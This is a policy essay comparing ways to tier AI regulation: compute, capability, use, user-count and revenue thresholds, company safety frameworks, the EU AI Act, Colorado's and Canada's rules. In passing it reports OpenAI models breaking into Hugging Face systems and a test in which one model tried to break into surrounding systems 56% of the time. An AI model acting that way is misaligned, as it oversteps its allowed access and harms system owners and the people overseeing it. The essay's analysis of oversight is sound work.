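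OpenAI then had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences had to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which gave the models a hard task to solve, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. How far such tests can be trusted is a separate problem. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. Only a small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

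OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and decided that the safeguards were adequate. An internal safety group advises the company's leadership on such decisions, and a board committee oversees them. In August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but agencies that test at a company's invitation cannot veto its decisions.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the pledge to pause

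Anthropic reached the opposite decision about the top level for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help to more expert teams with weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

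The first finding requires safeguards that Anthropic already had. CB-1 closely resembles an older threshold, for which the company introduced protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These were mainly filters to block dangerous biological answers, along with better security for the weights. Because of the second finding, Opus 5.5 did not have to meet whatever requirements CB-2 would have imposed. Anthropic set both levels and made both judgements, as OpenAI did with Astra.

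Outsiders should probably worry more about a finding like "not CB-2" than about one like "Critical". A company takes on burdens and invites scrutiny when it announces that its model has crossed a line. It avoids those burdens if it finds that the model has stayed below the line, and a mistake in that finding may go unnoticed until somebody is hurt.

Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

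The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company removes only one source of risk and may also remove a good part of the industry's safety research. But it makes the safeguard depend on what rivals do, and each rival can reason in the same way. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warned two years earlier that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors as part of the background, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Only a rule that binds every company avoids this problem, and companies have trouble making such a rule for one another.

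### Who could overrule them

No American authority has a standing power to review a company's finding and substitute its own. California can take a large developer to court for breaking its published framework, but the developer writes the framework and may revise it. OpenAI had already announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The federal government has other tools, such as the national-security directive it used against Anthropic in June, but none is a procedure for checking whether a model is at CB-2.

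The European Commission comes closest, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models. It can evaluate such a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and ultimately have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It could reject the conclusion that OpenAI or Anthropic drew from a label in a company document, though it couldn't make the company change the label. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so a company's private tiers are becoming part of the evidence it gives public authorities.

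### Capability in public law

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The underlying test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include:

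- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access, and its number of registered end users.

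This power is broad because no single criterion is decisive and some criteria concern a model's reach more than its ability. A provider must wait at least six months after the designation before requesting a reassessment.

The EU's test in Article 3(64) compares a model with its competitors, whereas the companies' tests, such as OpenAI's Critical level, describe what a model can do. A model can therefore drop out of the EU's tier while remaining just as dangerous, as it can under a relative compute threshold.

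In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes something similar for the United States. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models largely by agreement with their developers, to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult companies and update the definition regularly. She points out that under compute thresholds, two equally capable models can fall under different rules. The Center for Data Innovation, which published her article, belongs to a think tank that receives money from technology companies, but her point about unequal treatment holds regardless of that funding.

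Her proposal has the same conflict as a compute threshold, since she wants the category to catch dangerous models but also to stay relatively small. Congress would have to tell CAISI which aim comes first. Congress would also have to give the office access to unreleased models, because it can't apply a definition based on capability without measuring what those models can do.

### From ability to risk

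Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a dangerous ability is not by itself a risk. A risk threshold sets a limit on likelihood and severity together. Other industries use such limits routinely. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

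Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to decide where capability thresholds belong. A simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could work for biological weapons:

added yearly risk ≈ A × B × U

A is the number of serious attempts each year, B is the chance that the attackers get past a model's safeguards, and U is how much the model's help raises their chance of success. With two attempts a year, a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and an increase of half a percentage point, the added risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.005, or 1 in 1,000 a year. If society accepts only 1 in 10,000, the developer can strengthen the safeguards until attackers have a 1% chance of getting past them. Otherwise, it has to treat any model that raises their chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points as too dangerous. This limit is a capability threshold based on the risk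 society accepts. It would need to be halved if intelligence agencies learned that the number of attempts had doubled.

Nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies understand their models while governments know more about the people who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, and it can hide that bias behind calculations that look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They think regulators should ideally set the risk thresholds, since the harm would fall on people outside the company.

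### The same expected toll

Multiplying likelihood by severity can conceal a choice about values. Suppose one system brings a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of an accident that kills 100 people, and another brings a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 10,000. The expected toll is the same:

1/100 × 100 = 1 death a year

1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 death a year

According to Koessler and colleagues, Dutch nuclear regulators limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 10^-5 / N². The limit is therefore 10^-7 for 100 deaths (N = 10) and 10^-11 for 10,000 deaths (N = 1,000), so the larger accident must be 10,000 times less likely. Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths would require it to be only 100 times less likely.

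| | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance in the example | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Dutch limit on the yearly chance | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| How far the example exceeds the limit | 100,000 times | 10 million times |

Both systems would exceed the limit, but the one with the larger accident would exceed it by a factor a hundred times greater. If the regulators divided by N instead of N², both would exceed it by the same factor.

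There are decent reasons for the stricter rule. A hundred casualties may fill a region's hospitals, while ten thousand would overwhelm them and cause further deaths. Regulators also learn less from experience about rare disasters. Over 50 years, the smaller accident has about a 40% chance of happening at least once, so a regulator might find out that an estimate was wrong. The larger one has a chance of about 0.5%, so the regulator would learn almost nothing from 50 years without an accident. However, a death in a small accident is as great a loss as a death in a large one, and money spent on preventing the rare catastrophe might have saved more lives elsewhere.

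Experienced regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI companies also decide how much risk to accept when they release powerful models, but they don't state a number.

### What specialists want

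*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) asked experts who should set such thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeds them. Of the 379 people invited, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Forty-five people took part in a separate public consultation.

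The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (-1.43) and, less strongly, opposed letting governments do so alone (-0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). For checking whether a system has crossed a threshold, they favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) or the companies (0.79).

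Participants agreed that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards (1.23), and that it should pause if it can't provide adequate ones (0.83). Schuett and colleagues noted in August 2025 that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already contained similar commitments. Anthropic withdrew its own six months later. Participants were split on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (an average of 0.00), mainly because they distrusted current estimates of risk. Private-sector participants were much less supportive than the rest of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

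These averages describe the views of people who already work on AI policy, and only 116 of them finished the survey. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them seem more popular than they are. These limitations do not easily explain the rejection of company control, though, since about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector came from private firms.

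The meeting behind Caputo and colleagues' memo brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, who discussed in more detail how tiers should work. They favour numerical estimates where the evidence allows, for example in cybersecurity, where companies already report many incidents and small attacks are likely to come before large ones. For harms that are hard to count, such as damage to fundamental rights, they suggest describing a set of scenarios and assigning a system to a tier according to how much of each scenario has come true. Because any measurement may be wrong, they want a safety margin below each boundary, wider in the higher tiers. Astra's treatment in August roughly applied such a margin, since "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger controls.

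Caputo and colleagues firmly hold that the public and its governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, even though companies have most of the expertise. They are less sure who should choose the safeguards. A regulator could set a limit on total risk and let each company find the cheapest way to stay under it, which rewards invention but requires trust in the company's figures. Or it could require particular measures, such as security against theft of the weights, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think the second approach may be better while the science is young.

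## How can oversight rise with a system's effect on people?

A program that ranks job applicants can cost someone a career even if it is far too weak to hack anything or help build a weapon. Compute and capability thresholds both miss it. To cover such systems, lawmakers have tied duties to the use a system serves, to the number of people it reaches and how badly it could hurt them, and to the size of the company behind it. (Size is not an effect on people, but it is a rough sign of how many people a company's products touch.)

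### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as product-safety law at heart, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. Below the bans come the high-risk uses, most of them in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

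- biometrics, such as recognising faces or emotions
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
- education, including admissions and exam monitoring
- employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scores, and life and health insurance
- policing
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

A system in one of these areas is still exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming applications by date. It is not exempt if it profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt.

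According to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act*, Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 26 sets the duties of deployers, the organisations that use them. A provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, train it on suitable data, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance and needs no inspector's approval before selling the system. A deployer must follow the instructions, put a trained person in charge of human oversight, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

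Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these deployers as public bodies, private firms that deliver public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or insurance. The list leaves out ordinary private employers, although losing a job can affect someone as much as being refused a loan.

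The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III until December 2027. It also moved the start for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. That was a fair reason, since companies cannot follow standards that don't exist yet. But an applicant whom a program rejects in early 2027 will have to rely on data-protection and discrimination law instead.

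### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the original's duty of reasonable care and its requirement for annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Technology firms had warned that the cost of the original law would drive companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

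The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software used in a "consequential decision", one that affects a person's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, or the terms on which they get them. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters by name.

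A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision and look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. This definition of human oversight is unusually exact, and would rule out an employee who approves every result with a click. But the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which an employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could easily use as a reason to refuse.

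Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and until 2030 most offenders will first get 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can still sue under discrimination law, but not under this act. For the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act will apply for only half of that year, but having less than one person to oversee all the state's employers, banks and landlords still comes close to exempting them in practice.

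### One model, two jobs

Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose language model that is below every compute threshold. A food company uses it in a chatbot that drafts recipes. A recruitment firm builds a tool on the same model to rank job applicants and sells it to employers.

| Who | Recipes | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (EU) | Technical documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | The same |
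| Firm that builds the tool (EU) | Transparency, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI | All the provider duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Employer (EU) | Not applicable | Human oversight, logs, and notice to workers and applicants, from December 2027 |
| Firm that builds the tool (Colorado) | None under the new act | Information for employers on intended uses, training data and known limits |
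| Employer (Colorado) | Not applicable | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |

The model developer's duties are the same in both columns, but the recruitment firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act because it used a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose.

A list of uses is an imprecise guide to risk, because a system with a harmless purpose can still produce a dangerous answer. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot suggested a drink that would have given off chlorine gas, after users entered cleaning products as ingredients. Ordinary consumer law has to cover cases like that.

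A manager who pastes job applications into an ordinary chatbot is harder to classify. Colorado's law excludes general chatbots if their terms forbid use in consequential decisions and nobody intends them for that purpose. The chatbot's maker would therefore probably have no duties under the law. The manager probably would, because she intends to use the chatbot for hiring, though the attorney general is unlikely to find out.

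### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government grades its own systems by the severity of their effects. Before launching software that makes or supports an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The rule applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

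The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The largest shares go to the data the system uses (55 points) and its effects on people's rights, health and finances (52). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the final percentage is:

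100 × R / 169, if M is below 80% of 77

100 × 0.85 × R / 169, if M is 80% of 77 or more

A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. If the department has at least 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 48% and the system drops to Level II. With fewer than 62, the score stays at 56%.

A system's impact level determines which duties apply. The table follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments to the directive in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

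| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | Documentation and courses | The department's top official |
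| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | At least two experts | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision, and anyone refused a benefit or service must get an explanation specific to their case. At Level I, the software may decide alone. The Government of Canada published one assessment in which a system for managing claims workload scored 30 points. This score placed it at Level I, so it needed neither expert review nor a public notice.

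Departments score themselves, and an official who does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On risk questions, this means that not knowing counts as low risk, so a department that never asked its supplier how an algorithm works could score lower than one that did. The directive partly remedies this by requiring departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

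### Compliance with assessments and audits

Little published evidence shows whether impact assessments change what organisations do. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not make clear what a "meaningful explanation" was or when departments had to publish their assessments, and did not require them to release anything about completed expert reviews. The 2023 text requires at least a summary of each review before launch. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian parliamentarians that people applying it looked for a standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca.

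The results are worse for private employers in New York City, which has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. A team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Colorado's test leaves similar room for interpretation, although the attorney general may write rules that narrow it.

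### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, has a threshold that is much easier to check. A service can enter the top tier if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in that tier. OpenAI got four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Law Society of Ireland, 2026, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*).

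ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users, more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. It was less clear whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should look at what a service does for its users. The Commission acted ten months after OpenAI disclosed, in October 2025, that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for a while.

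This trigger counts the users of a service, so it misses people who encounter the same model in other companies' products. Rishi Bommasani addressed this problem in *Drawing Lines*, a 2023 essay for the research centre Stanford CRFM. He compared four possible bases for sorting foundation models into tiers: the developer, the resources spent on the model, test results, and demonstrated impact. He preferred impact because harm to society is the reason for scrutiny. Impact also works across different types of model. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, contributed to the spread of AI-generated pornography, though it took far less compute to train than the leading language models.

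Bommasani's main concern was how to measure a model's impact. An authority could count the applications built on a model or add up their users, but adding up users treats someone practising Spanish on Duolingo the same as a client of the bank Morgan Stanley. No government was tracking which applications used which models. He therefore proposed requiring anyone who registers a high-risk system in the EU's public database to name the foundation models inside it. Regulators could then set a model's tier by the number of high-risk systems that depend on it, or by how many areas of Annex III those systems cover. This would also work for open-weight models, whose developers cannot see who uses them. The final AI Act kept a weaker version of the idea by including business and end users among the criteria for designating a systemic-risk model.

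### The size of the company

California and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, according to the National Law Review, so a parent company cannot avoid the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would also base duties on the developer's size.

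The two state laws apply a revenue test only after a developer has passed the compute threshold. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of particular models. The rules would cover a company based on its own characteristics, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. Banking law works in much the same way, since supervisors oversee the whole bank rather than license each loan.

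Placing duties on the company is attractive because many dangers arise from how a company behaves. It may guard its model weights badly or run reckless experiments even if none of its models crosses a threshold. Duties on the company would also cover unreleased models, and they would not depend on how it counts compute or on whether a new version is a separate model.

Bommasani firmly rejected company size as a trigger for oversight, because start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built the most influential models while some very large firms made only narrow ones. His argument no longer fits the leading developers, which now earn billions of dollars a year, but it still applies to any small laboratory that makes a breakthrough. A trigger based on spending would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which one based on revenue would miss. Neither would cover a small team that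 adapts an open-weight model for a dangerous purpose.

### Weak systems with large effects

The best reason to consider impact is that some of the worst automated harms have come from very simple software. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, then used the estimates to demand repayments from more than 400,000 people, many of whom owed nothing. Averaging requires no machine learning, so the scheme might not count as AI under the EU's definition, but it would fall under Canada's directive, which applies to any "system, tool, or statistical model" that a department uses for such decisions.

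In May 2026, the Trump administration announced plans to test frontier models before release. Data & Society, a research institute, responded with *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, which calls for oversight throughout development and use, not only "in a lab environment" and not only of models labelled "frontier". The statement notes that CAISI, which was due to run the tests, had itself said that monitoring after release is crucial. It also criticises the proposed working group for reportedly including government and industry but no unions, consumer groups or affected communities.

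The criticism is right about systems like Robodebt. Laboratory tests can show whether a model writes working attacks, but not how a welfare office will treat people whose income changes every month. The criticism is a weaker reason to delay tests for hacking or weapons, where field evidence would mean an actual attack. Data & Society objects to relying on laboratory tests alone and does not ask for them to be delayed.

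### Late duties and small users

Opponents of impact triggers say that they take effect too late. This is true of triggers based on user counts, because a service has to reach millions of people before its duties begin, and by then its developer has made the choices that shape it. Stanford CRFM's essay concedes this. The objection is weaker against triggers based on lists of uses. An EU provider must meet the high-risk requirements before it sells a hiring tool, and Canadian officials fill in their first questionnaire at the design stage.

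Unreleased systems are a more serious gap. The more capable of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no customers and made no decisions about anyone's job or loan. Canada's directive explicitly leaves out systems in test environments. A law that relies on impact therefore needs a second trigger for work inside the laboratory, based on capability or on the company, because a better questionnaire or a lower user threshold would still not cover these systems.

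Rules on use also bind far more people than rules on models. A compute threshold affects a few dozen developers at most, but Colorado's act applies to any business in the state that uses software to help decide whom to hire, with no general exemption for small employers. The act keeps their burden fairly low by having the software's developer write the documentation and letting employers give notice through a prominent link on their job pages, but explaining each rejection takes more work. Some small firms may go back to reading every application themselves. That is not clearly better for applicants, because human recruiters also discriminate and usually leave fewer records of how they decided.

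## Are tiers a good idea, and which trigger catches which system?

Every trigger described so far misses some systems. To compare the triggers, I'll apply each one to five hypothetical systems. I invented the figures, but each system resembles one that exists or soon could.

- **Biology model:** A university group trains it on protein and virus sequences with 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It predicts which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, and about 2,000 researchers use it free of charge.
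- **Chatbot:** A billion people use it every month, 120 million of them in the EU. It runs on a cheap model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, has no unusual abilities and earns $4 billion a year from advertising.
- **Welfare algorithm:** A government agency decides 400,000 benefit claims a year with a formula that has a dozen variables. Sixty officials operate it.
- **Laboratory model:** A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales trains it with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It can write working cyberattacks, and only the company's 500 employees use it.
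- **Open-weight model:** A company with $80 million in yearly revenue trains it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. It can do what the best closed models could do five months earlier, including some serious hacking.

The triggers in the table are the EU and American compute thresholds, a fixed level of dangerous ability, a list of uses like the AI Act's, 45 million EU users, and $500 million in revenue. The table treats each trigger as if it were the only one.

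| System | Compute | Capability | Use | Users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | No | Yes, if someone tests its biological skills | No | No | No |
| Chatbot | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare algorithm | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratory model | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it | No | No | No |
| Open-weight model | In the EU, but not in the American states | Yes, if someone tests it | Only for a firm that uses it in, say, hiring | Nobody can count them | No |

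The capability, use and users triggers together catch all five systems. Adding a compute trigger catches no more of them, but each "yes" in the capability column depends on a test, and an authority needs an easy way to decide which models to test.

### How the systems slip through

The biology model escapes the compute trigger, as do two real models, the protein-design model ESM3 and Evo 2. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The usual formula puts its training compute at roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Evo 2's makers released everything, including the parameters and the training data. They had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, but no compute threshold required this.

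Some existing tools are more worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing individual follow-up). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), apparently drawing on the same index, reports that 61.5% of the most worrying tools are fully open source, which would be eight of the 13. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from controls around them.

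A capability test can also miss the biology model if it measures only general ability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out narrow systems with dangerous skills, and suggest auditing any system that meets at least one of several thresholds.

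The chatbot matters because so many people use it. If each user has 20 conversations a month and one conversation in a million contributes to serious harm, that is 20,000 cases a month from a model that would look unremarkable in a laboratory. The welfare algorithm also affects many people, but a user count would include only the 60 officials who operate it, not the 400,000 claimants.

The laboratory model has no customers, so neither the revenue trigger nor the user trigger would cover it. The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would work better, because this start-up would probably pass their suggested threshold of $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Duties on the company would also cover risks that arise when it combines models. In one of their examples, a highly capable agent lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, but a weaker model in the same company has it. Tests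 of either model alone could miss what the two can do together.

The open-weight model may escape the EU's capability test, which compares models with the most advanced ones. A fixed capability threshold would catch it, since being five months behind the leaders does not make its attacks any less harmful to a hospital with old software.

### California's criteria for choosing a trigger

Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for policy advice after he vetoed SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing triggers based on the law's purpose. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can use headcount or revenue. They should use test results if they worry about misuse, and a model's impact if they worry about large-scale disruption.

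Three practical criteria limit the choice of trigger: how early the figure can be known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing matters because a developer can hardly follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that they apply. The next table applies these criteria to the five triggers.

| Trigger | Earliest measurement | Ease of measurement | Outside check |
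|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimate before training | Fairly standard methods, but disputes about what to count | Possible through whoever runs the computers |
| Capability | After training, with earlier forecasts | Tests exist, but experts disagree about which to trust | Possible with access to the model |
| Use | When someone chooses a purpose | Depends on how clearly the law defines each use | Hard if users classify themselves, as in New York City |
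| Users | After release | Easy for a hosted service, nearly impossible for open weights | Possible from the operator's records |
| Revenue | After sales begin | Easy | Possible from audited accounts |

Revenue is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues repeat his earlier objection to using company size as a trigger, and add that it could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. California's legislators nonetheless put a revenue test into SB 53 three months later. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as a first filter. They find test results and observed impact more promising, but not yet practical enough.

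Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing three weeks after the California report, avoid one of its objections by counting only spending on advanced AI, so a supermarket chain that buys a chatbot would not qualify, however large it was. They also object that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, though a law that requires developers to test for them largely avoids this problem.

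Their spending trigger has a gap too, because it would miss dangerous systems behind the frontier. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those systems. Among the constructed cases, the trigger would miss the biology model and probably the open-weight model.

### A layered design

Combining triggers is a fairly common idea. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, would start with training compute and adapt the scope later, perhaps by considering a model's training data, its number of users or its dangerous capabilities. A law that covered all five constructed systems could have four layers:

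1. A light floor for every system. Someone is legally responsible for it and must report serious incidents.
2. A cheap filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look.
3. A capability test for those models, with safeguards that depend on the results.
4. Separate duties for consequential uses and for services with a very large number of users, whatever model is inside.

The floor should apply to anyone who supplies a system to others or uses one in ways that affect other people. A company that makes a spam filter would have nothing to file unless something went badly wrong, and a hobbyist who runs a model at home would have no routine duties. Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reporting to cost companies relatively little, because they would report only when an incident happens. They recommend starting with a short, precise list of harms, with mandatory reporting for developers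 and voluntary reporting for users.

Incident reporting will miss some problems. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few people report adverse reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. But the floor also requires a named responsible person, so an authority that hears about a problem from a newspaper or a patient knows whom to ask.

The filter could combine a low compute threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the 10^23 in President Biden's order. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers above the biological threshold had to tell the government about their cybersecurity and their attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. A filter could also work without measuring compute. RAND is building a system in which a language model reads technical descriptions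 of new biological tools and flags the worrying ones for experts. The system would search the web for new tools, so it could find some whose developers had never heard of the rules.

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only as long as the models below them are not dangerous. An authority could check this by testing a small random sample of those models each year, much as tax offices audit some ordinary returns. If the sample included a dangerous model, the authority would know that the threshold needed changing.

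The capability test also needs repeating when someone gives a model new tools or a lasting memory because, as Ansari notes, these additions can turn a fairly modest model into a powerful agent.

Here is how the five cases would fare:

| System | Reason for testing | Likely result of the test | Duties for use or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | Biological training data | Controls on who can use it | None |
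| Chatbot | Compute above 10^24 FLOP | No further duties | Assessment and reduction of harm to users |
| Welfare algorithm | None | Not applicable | Assessment before launch, explanations and human review |
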